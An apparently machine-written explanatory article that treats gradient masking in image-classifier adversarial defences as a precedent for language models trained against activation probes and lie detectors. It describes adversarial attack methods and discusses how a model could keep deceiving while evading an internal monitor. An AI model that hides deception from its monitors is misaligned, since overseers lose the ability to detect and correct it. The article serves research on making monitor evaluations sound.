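# Gradient masking in image classifiers as a precedent for language models that hide from internal monitors

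## Image attacks, internal monitors and the terms both fields use

When a test that developers use in training stops finding a fault, the fault may be gone or the test may have stopped working. Researchers first faced this problem with image classifiers, the programs that sort pictures into categories. Many defences published between 2016 and 2020 looked robust only because of gradient masking, which means that the defended model's gradients no longer helped an attacker find inputs that fooled it, although such inputs still existed. The same problem now applies to large language models. Developers can build a detector that reads a language model's internal activations and flags behaviour such as deception, then train the model to trigger that detector less often. The outcome is removal if the deception stops, and hiding if it continues but the detector no longer flags it.

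The image case is a useful precedent for the language case only to the extent that the two kinds of training are alike. The two fields describe their training in different terms, so the comparison has to start with those terms.

### An image classifier and its gradients

An image classifier takes a picture x as a list of pixel values. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three for each pixel. The classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest logit. The logits depend on both x and the model's parameters θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

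The loss L(θ, x, y) measures the model's error. It is small when the model gives the correct label y a high probability, and large when it doesn't. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters many thousands of small steps in the opposite direction.

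The same calculation also yields the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. It has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose and the others stayed the same. Whereas training changes the model to lower the loss on fixed pictures, an attack leaves the model unchanged and alters the picture to raise the loss.

### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

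An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. For images, the limit is usually on the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") norm, which is the largest change to any single value. A limit of ε means that the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10's small pictures and 4/255 for ImageNet's larger photographs, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Changes of that size should not change the true label, so any change in the model's answer counts as an error.

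Real attackers don't have to respect such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues call this way of stating the problem highly limited. They keep it because it makes a claim of robustness precise enough to refute, and because a model that fails under a tight limit will almost certainly fail under a looser, more realistic one.

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

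x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

A toy classifier labels two-pixel images as "cat" or "dog". It computes a score s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5 and gives "cat" the probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps any score to a value between 0 and 1. For a cat picture with pixels (0.6, 0.5), the score is 0.3, the probability of "cat" is 57%, and the loss is 0.55. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is (−1.28, 0.85), so the loss rises if the first pixel gets darker and the second brighter. With ε = 0.1, the FGSM step changes the pixels to (0.5, 0.6). The score falls to −0.2, the probability of "cat" drops to 45%, and the loss rises to 0.80, so the classifier now labels the picture "dog".

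The step moved the score by 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, and the same kind of sum explains why invisible changes can be enough in real pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no single pixel moves by more than ε. With 3,072 input values, an average weight of 0.05 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 4.8.

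For the toy classifier, one step finds the worst change that the limit allows, but this is not guaranteed for a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst change if the gradient is constant throughout the permitted region. If the gradient changes direction as the image changes, a single long step can miss the worst change.

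Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with this by taking shorter steps and computing the gradient afresh at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the picture back inside the limit whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ limit the projection is plain clipping, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe. With α = 0.04 in the toy example, the first pixel goes from 0.60 to 0.56, then to 0.52, then to 0.48, and clipping returns it to 0.50. Attackers usually begin from a random point inside the limit and repeat the whole attack from several such points.

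FGSM and PGD both rely entirely on the gradient. If it is zero, or too erratic to give a useful direction, they can fail even on a model that has many adversarial examples.

### What the attacker knows, and what a failed attack proves

A white-box attacker has the full model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's internals. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a version in which this attacker can submit any input and observe the output. The attacker's success then depends heavily on how many queries are allowed and how much each output reveals.

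Black-box attackers can work without the target model's gradients. In the attack described in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker trains a substitute model on the target's outputs, uses the substitute's gradients to build adversarial examples, and tries them on the target. This can succeed because different models often misclassify the same adversarial examples.

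Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), they do so because full access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. An older reason is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a designer should assume the adversary knows how the defence works, since such secrets leak.

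The standard measure of a defence is robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues define its ideal form as the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute that for a network of useful size, so in practice robust accuracy means the fraction still classified correctly under a stated attack. This figure is an upper bound, because no attack can push it below the true value. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and PGD flips 400 of those, its robust accuracy under PGD is 50%. A better attack might flip 550 and lower the figure to 35%.

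A weak test can err only by overstating the model's robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a paper on combining attacks, repeats a warning from earlier work that testing at a single fixed ε can make a failed attack look like real robustness.

### Training against an attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

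min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the picture and E is the average over pictures and their labels. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change that most increases this model's loss. The developer solves the outer part by finding parameters that keep the loss small even under that change. If the inner maximum were exact and the loss at it were close to zero, no attack within the limit could succeed.

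Finding the true maximum loss within the limit is intractable for a large network, so the developer approximates it with FGSM or PGD. The developer attacks each training picture, replaces the original with the attacked version, and takes an ordinary training step. The guarantee is therefore only as strong as the attack. Developers have a reason to choose FGSM, the weaker attack, because it needs one extra gradient calculation per picture, while a ten-step PGD attack needs ten. The developer wants a low loss at the worst point within the limit, but the procedure trains the model to have a low loss at whatever point the attack reaches.

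### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of them, called activations. Activations carry more than the wording of the text. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that language models learn internal features for abstract concepts such as factuality or intent.

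An internal monitor is a detector that reads these activations to flag a behaviour. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) contrasts it with a text monitor, a second language model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. The internal monitor needs much less computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. It can also score every token as the model writes.

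The commonest internal monitor is a probe, a small classifier, often linear, that a developer trains on activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose work fed into the misuse probes that Google runs on its Gemini models, give the linear version as an average over the n tokens of a text:

score = (1/n) · (w·a₁ + w·a₂ + … + w·aₙ)

Here aⱼ is the list of activations for token j at one chosen layer, usually near the middle of the model, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The developer adds a constant b and applies the function σ from the toy example to get a number between 0 and 1. To find w and b, the developer collects texts with known labels, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fits the probe to tell them apart. The probe has the same mathematical form as the cat-and-dog classifier, but takes activations as input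 instead of pixels. The lie detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) is a close variant that uses only the activations at the last token of an answer.

The monitor flags every answer that scores above a threshold. Suppose a test set holds 200 deceptive answers and 1,000 honest ones, and the monitor flags 180 of the deceptive answers and 10 of the honest ones. The true positive rate is the share of deceptive answers that it flags, here 90%. The false positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags, here 1%. A lower threshold raises both rates and a higher one reduces both, so a developer cannot choose them separately without building a better probe. Cundy and Gleave expect commercial pressure to favour few false alarms, since each one costs money to review, even though the monitor then misses more lies.

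A probe can have a high true positive rate by detecting something that tends to accompany deception, rather than deception itself. Prasad and colleagues distinguish between showing that activations contain information about a concept and showing that the model uses that information to produce its answer. A probe that predicts well across many contexts shows the first, but it may still be detecting only a correlate of deception. To show the second, a researcher has to alter the activations and see the behaviour change.

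### Rewards, preferences and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a language model (the "policy", written π) produces a response y to a prompt x, a reward function returns a number r(x, y), and the training algorithm makes responses with high reward more probable. The algorithm uses only this number and doesn't need the reward function's gradient, so the reward can come from a program, a human rater or another model. One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with those of the others in the group.

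When a program can check a model's answers, it can also supply the reward for training. No such program exists for most of what people want from a chatbot, so developers use preference learning instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text and trained a model to predict their choices.

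The usual formula for comparing two responses is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers response A to response B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), so the probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and 73% when A's reward is higher by 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The language model generates nothing during DPO training, whereas under GRPO it learns from its own responses and can produce ones that aren't in the data.

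A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and hard optimisation finds its errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Ziegler and colleagues write the reward after the charge as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

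where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to it, and β sets the price. If the model in training gives a response eight times the probability that the reference model does, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.21 of its reward. Averaged over the model's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

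Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the text coherent and partly to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores are still meaningful. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits it. The penalty loosely resembles ε, the hard limit on how much an attacker may change an image, since both keep an optimiser near its starting point. But the penalty discourages large changes to the model's behaviour during training without setting a hard limit on them.

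### Why put a monitor into training

One argument for using internal monitors in training is that supervision is expensive. Checking whether a long answer is factually correct can take a capable model, a web search and several steps of reasoning for each claim. Prasad and colleagues propose a probe as a cheaper substitute that can score every attempt. Deception is also hard to supervise, because a labeller who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it to the truth, and preference learning then rewards lying. Cundy and Gleave consider a scheme in which a lie detector sends suspicious answers to a more careful and expensive reviewer. They point out that giving labellers a "deception alarm" amounts to the same thing, and they expect developers to adopt such schemes to save money.

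Developers can use a monitor in training in several ways. It can influence the labels from which a reward model learns, as in Cundy and Gleave's scheme. Its scores can also serve as the reward or as a penalty on the reward. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes using a lie detector's scores as a penalty to push a model towards honesty. Because a probe is a simple differentiable function, a developer can also compute gradients through it to the language model's parameters. This gives training something like white-box access to the monitor, while reinforcement learning on the scores alone is closer to a black-box attack by queries.

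The objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people start to aim at it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* warns that a model can learn to evade the particular monitor and continue the behaviour in a form that the probe misses. Some critics call training against one's own interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", since a developer who does it may lose the tool that would have revealed the failure. Cundy and Gleave concede that their own scheme leaves the incentive to lie in place, because a lie that labellers prefer and the detector misses still earns the highest reward.

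A drop in the share of answers a monitor flags does not show whether the model deceives less or the monitor misses more. Suppose a model deceives in 40% of its answers and the monitor catches 95% of those. Ignoring false alarms, it flags 38% of all answers. If it flags only 2% after training, deception may have fallen to about 2% of answers while the monitor works as well as before, or the model may still deceive in 40% of its answers while the monitor's true positive rate has fallen to 5%. Adversarial training has the same ambiguity. An attack's success rate is the share of pictures that have an adversarial example within the limit, multiplied by the share of those for which the attack finds one, and training can lower either share.

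## Defences that hid the gradient by design

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced the name gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the most similar picture in its training set. The label can change only when a different training picture becomes the closest one, so almost any tiny change to the input leaves it the same. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no gradient to follow even though small changes that flip the label can still exist.

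Masking fails as a defence because an attacker can find the directions in which a model is sensitive without using the model's gradient. The substitute attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* starts with only a few pictures, such as ten of each digit. The attacker trains a substitute on the target's labels for these pictures, moves each picture a short way in a direction that changes the substitute's output, gets the target's labels for the new pictures, and trains the substitute again. Three rounds turn 100 pictures into 800 queries. With 800 queries and a generous limit of ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM examples built on a simple substitute fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

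Amazon and Google had only kept their models' parameters private, but a masked model also denies the attacker usable gradients and can also be attacked through a substitute model. The attacker trains the substitute in the ordinary way, so it learns roughly the same boundaries between categories as the target and still has gradients the attacker can use.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It changes the last step of a classifier, the softmax function, which turns the logits z into probabilities F:

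Fᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σₗ e^(zₗ/T)

T, called the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value evens out the probabilities. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% at T = 1, but 37.9%, 32.6% and 29.5% at T = 20.

Distillation was originally a way to copy a large network into a smaller one. In the defensive version, both networks are the same size. The developer trains the first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training picture. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". The developer then trains the second network at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels. Before deploying it, the developer resets the temperature to 1.

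Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect this to help. Labels that record the likeness between a 7 and a 1 should discourage the network from fitting single pictures too tightly. The high temperature should also make its output less sensitive to each pixel xⱼ, because differentiating the softmax gives

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · Fᵢ · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

and, for fixed logits, the whole expression shrinks as T grows. The finished network runs at T = 1, where the factor 1/T has no effect. Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the network's weights, and acknowledged that this needed further formal analysis.

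Their experiments seemed to confirm that distillation protected the network. The attack changed at most 112 pixels, each by a large amount, to make the network give a chosen wrong label. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, distillation at temperature T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Protection grew with temperature, as the theory predicted. On MNIST, the attack succeeded 91% of the time at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 1.34% at T = 20. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported a similar result for FGSM, whose success rate on MNIST fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%.

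Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients. With distillation at T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother model. But a classifier with ten categories has to change its answer somewhere, and a tiny gradient at one picture doesn't show how far away that change is.

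*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) identified the cause within a year. Training changes the logits, which the argument from 1/T treats as fixed. Because training divides the logits by T but still rewards confident answers, the network learns logits about T times larger. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. When the developer sets T back to 1, the softmax receives these large logits undivided and gives one category a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0.

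For example, the cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section gave the cat picture a score of 0.3. If the developer multiplies every score by 100, that becomes 30, and the probability of "cat" is so close to 1 (within about 10⁻¹³) that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the gap between this probability and 1, so the computed gradient is zero for both pixels and an FGSM step doesn't change the picture. But the label depends only on whether the score is positive, which multiplying by 100 doesn't change. The altered picture (0.5, 0.6), which fooled the original classifier, now scores −20 instead of −0.2, so the classifier still labels it "dog".

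Dividing the logits by T again inside the attack fixes the problem. With that change and two smaller ones, Carlini and Wagner got the wrong label they had chosen in 96.4% of attempts against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. They warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack against distilled networks, but the comparison provides no evidence that distillation made the network harder to fool.

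In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the same two researchers skipped the softmax altogether. Their attack works on the logits and tries to raise the target category's logit above all the others:

minimise max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

Here t is the wrong label the attacker wants, and κ sets how confidently the model should give it. The attack keeps the change to the picture small, and it succeeded on every attempt against distilled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had only made the older attacks fail more often.

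For randomly chosen target labels, the average distance to an adversarial example, measured as straight-line distance across all pixels, was 2.2 for distilled networks and 1.76 for ordinary ones on MNIST, and 0.60 and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. That may be a small real gain, but the attack success rates originally reported for distillation had suggested near immunity. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* also reports that FGSM still did badly against distilled networks after the researchers divided the logits by T, although the same change made other attacks work. They could not explain why. If they had tried only FGSM with this change, they might have concluded that the defence worked.

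Attackers can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* reports that FGSM failed when applied directly to distilled networks but succeeded through a substitute model at every temperature tested. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, adversarial examples built on an ordinary network also transferred to a distilled one, although they needed a higher confidence setting (κ = 40 instead of 20) to succeed every time.

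*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs still less information because it uses only the model's final label. It starts from a picture that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original picture, keeping a step only if the model still gives a wrong label. The attack never computes a gradient, so gradient masking cannot stop it. It found changes of similar size on distilled and ordinary networks. On MNIST, the median squared distance per pixel value was 0.0042 with distillation and 0.0036 without. However, the attack needs many more model evaluations than a gradient attack. For one large photograph classifier, it needed about 1.2 million per picture to converge fully, whereas the gradient attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* needed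 about 16,000 evaluations and as many gradient calculations.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

After distillation failed, researchers began to test defences with iterative attacks such as PGD, and new defences appeared that withstood those attacks too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that many of these defences contained a component that broke the gradient calculation. They called the result obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that comes from a defence's design rather than from training. The designers did not necessarily intend the masking, and some had added the component for another purpose. The paper distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients and gives an attack technique for each.

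**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes an operation that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels lack a useful derivative because both involve rounding, and a rounded value stays constant under a small change and then jumps. Many such defences have the form f(g(x)), where g cleans up the image x and f is an ordinary classifier.

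The answer is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A gradient calculation has a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which works back from the output to the pixels. The attacker runs the real g in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth stand-in in the backward pass. Since a cleaning step should leave a picture nearly unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input:

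∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Suppose the designer makes the toy classifier round each pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. The true gradient at (0.61, 0.52) is zero, because rounding removes any tiny change to either pixel. With BPDA, the attacker rounds the picture to (0.6, 0.5) and computes the gradient there, which is (−1.28, 0.85), the same as for the undefended classifier. A step of 0.1 in each pixel gives (0.51, 0.62), which rounds to (0.5, 0.6) and which the classifier classifies as "dog".

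The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but Athalye and colleagues found that it still leads to an adversarial example over many steps. The real operation has to stay in the forward pass. When they used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another, because the attacker was then optimising against a different model from the one in use.

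**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they classify a picture. One such defence randomly resizes the picture and pads it with blank pixels at random positions. An attacker can compute the gradient for one set of random choices, but the classifier makes new choices the next time, and a change to the picture based on that gradient may no longer work.

The attacker responds by averaging, a technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

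∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

The attacker samples several random transformations at each step, averages their gradients and moves the image in the averaged direction. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off randomly chosen units inside the network. They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). The defence's designers had tested it only with single-step gradient attacks.

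**Vanishing and exploding gradients** come from long chains of computation. A defence may run a loop that repeatedly adjusts a picture before classifying it. To differentiate through the loop, the attacker has to multiply the derivatives of all its steps. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 0.8 per step shrinks the gradient to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, while a factor of 1.2 makes it grow about 80-million-fold.

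An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop g by changing variables. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g leaves its outputs unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker can then search over z using gradients of f(h(z)).

Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which relies on a generator, a network G that turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. To classify an input, Defense-GAN searches for the generated picture closest to it and classifies that picture instead. The attacker can search directly among generated pictures for one that looks like x but gets the wrong label:

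minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · L(G(z))

where c sets the balance between staying close to x and fooling the classifier, and this L is low when the classifier is wrong. The search always succeeded, at an average distance only 1.46 times that needed without the defence. So generated pictures include adversarial examples, and even a perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass them to the classifier unchanged. The real defence is imperfect. Its own search often ends at a slightly different generated picture, and this accident undid the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA on the real defence and fooled it on only 45% of pictures.

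In practice, the three techniques do not correspond one to one with the three kinds of obfuscation, because breaking some defences required two techniques at once. For example, Athalye and colleagues combined EOT for the randomness with BPDA for the missing derivative to attack a defence that rebuilt a picture from randomly chosen patches of clean pictures.

### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues proposed one of the most carefully tested of these defences in *Thermometer Encoding*. They built on Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples work because networks behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes add up. Thermometer encoding breaks the linearity by replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, entry k is 1 if the value is greater than k/10 and 0 otherwise, so a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel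 to 0.69 leaves the encoding the same, while raising it to 0.71 switches one more entry to 1.

PGD cannot work through such an encoding, because each entry is flat except where it jumps. Buckman and colleagues therefore built their own iterative attack, which searches over the encoded values, and used it both to test the network and to train it adversarially. They reported that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

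The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed that its white-box attack had missed some adversarial examples. That attack left the defended network's accuracy at about 80%. Examples built on a different network, which had adversarial training but no thermometer encoding, reduced accuracy to 67%, even though they were made without using the defended network's parameters. A white-box attacker can also use these transferred examples, so a thorough white-box attack would have reduced accuracy at least as much.

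Athalye and colleagues attacked the encoding with BPDA. In the backward pass, they replaced each jump with a ramp, which for ten levels is min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1). For a value of 0.66, the first six ramps have a slope of 1 and the other four have a slope of 0, so the attacker again learns how the loss depends on the pixel. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 0.031, compared with 50% under the designers' attack. With adversarial training, it fell to 30%.

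| Attack on the adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' white-box attack | 80% |
| Examples transferred from another adversarially trained network | 67% |
| BPDA | 30% |

Adversarial training without thermometer encoding reached about 50% accuracy at the same perturbation limit, compared with 30% with it, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the comparatively weak attack used in training. The encoding had obstructed that attack, so the network learned to resist only the examples the attack could find. Obfuscation can therefore make a model less robust, as well as making its test less reliable, if the developer uses the same attack for training and testing.

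### Nine defences from one conference

To learn how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness to white-box attack. They excluded two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. They attacked each of the nine under the limits its designers had stated. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these fully and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

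| Defence | Source of obfuscation | Data and limit | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Input transformations such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet, ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
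| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST, ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall size of the change rather than the largest change to any one value. Some designers combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives the accuracy of the defence alone. The rows use different datasets and limits, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

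The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy under attack. Cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on examples built against a first, kept 15% at half the perturbation limit, where Mądry's method keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues could not push either defence below the accuracy its designers had claimed. The cascade designers' figure was low because they had already tested their defence against a strong iterative attack.

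Several of the other papers had evidence that a particular gradient was hard to compute or use, and inferred that adversarial examples were hard to find. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which defended a classifier by randomly resizing and padding its inputs, tested an attack over a small fixed set of resizing patterns. That attack left 32.8% accuracy, and the paper dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a sample of the patterns at each step, and it reduced the accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. "PixelDefend" dismissed an attack on the complete system because its gradients would vanish and it would take too much computation. "Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations"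 reported that its white-box attacks failed, and attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random choices.

The figure of seven out of nine covers only one year's accepted papers at one conference, so it does not estimate how common the problem is among defences in general. It does show that reviewers and designers at the top of the field regularly failed to tell a broken attack from a robust model. The comparison with language models is also limited because a person had added the component that hid the gradient in all seven defences, whereas a developer who trains a language model against a probe adds no such component. These defences are better evidence about how tests fail than about what a model will learn when training rewards it for passing a test.

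### Measuring what an attack misses

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) gave the gap between a test and the truth a formal definition in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The true adversarial risk, written Risk(θ), is the quantity that adversarial training tries to minimise: the average loss at the worst permitted change to each picture. A real test uses a particular attack f, which returns some altered picture f(x) within the limit. The risk it finds is

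Risk(θ, f) = E[ L(θ, f(x), y) ]

and the difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = Risk(θ) − Risk(θ, f)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, the measured risk is 100% minus the robust accuracy. An obscurity of 30 percentage points then means 30 in every 100 pictures have an adversarial example that the attack fails to find.

The same subtraction applies to an internal monitor. The language model in the previous section still deceives in 40% of its answers while the monitor flags 2%, so the obscurity is 38 percentage points.

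The PixelDefend defence uses a generative model, which assigns a probability to any picture, to adjust each input towards a more probable picture nearby before classifying it. The adjustment is meant to remove whatever makes an input adversarial, on the assumption that adversarial examples are improbable pictures. Uesato and colleagues built their own version and attacked it with FGSM examples transferred from the undefended classifier, at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The defence kept 75% accuracy.

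They then attacked the complete system with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, which estimates a slope without a gradient calculation. The attacker picks a random direction v, with +1 or −1 for every pixel value, and evaluates the model a short distance δ on either side of the picture:

g = (J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)) / (2δ) · v

Here J is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce, and δ is the length of the trial step. In the toy classifier, J can be the score s, since a negative score means "dog". At the cat picture (0.6, 0.5) with δ = 0.1, the direction (1, −1) gives scores of 0.8 and −0.2, so g = (5, −5). The direction (1, 1) gives 0.4 and 0.2, so g = (1, 1). The average, (3, −2), is exactly the gradient of the score, and the attacker found it using only the score's values. Rounding the pixels to the nearest tenth would not change this result, because the trial steps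 are long enough to cross the jumps.

SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to under 10%, so its true risk is above 90% and its obscurity to the transferred attack is above 65 points. Athalye and colleagues had used BPDA to reduce accuracy from the 46% that the designers claimed with an ordinary classifier to 9%, a gap of 37 points. The gaps differ because the teams used different implementations and starting attacks, and obscurity always depends on both the attack and the model.

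In general, researchers can compute only a lower bound on obscurity. They can measure Risk(θ, f) by running the attack, but Risk(θ) is out of reach: even if each value in a small colour picture could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations to check. A second attack g can show that the true risk is at least Risk(θ, g), and therefore that

Obscurity(θ, f) ≥ Risk(θ, g) − Risk(θ, f)

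A third attack might raise the bound further. Uesato and colleagues say that a longer search might find more adversarial examples than their own attack on PixelDefend did, because SPSA took so much computation to run against that defence. The uncertainty disappears only when an attack reduces accuracy to zero, since the risk cannot exceed 100%.

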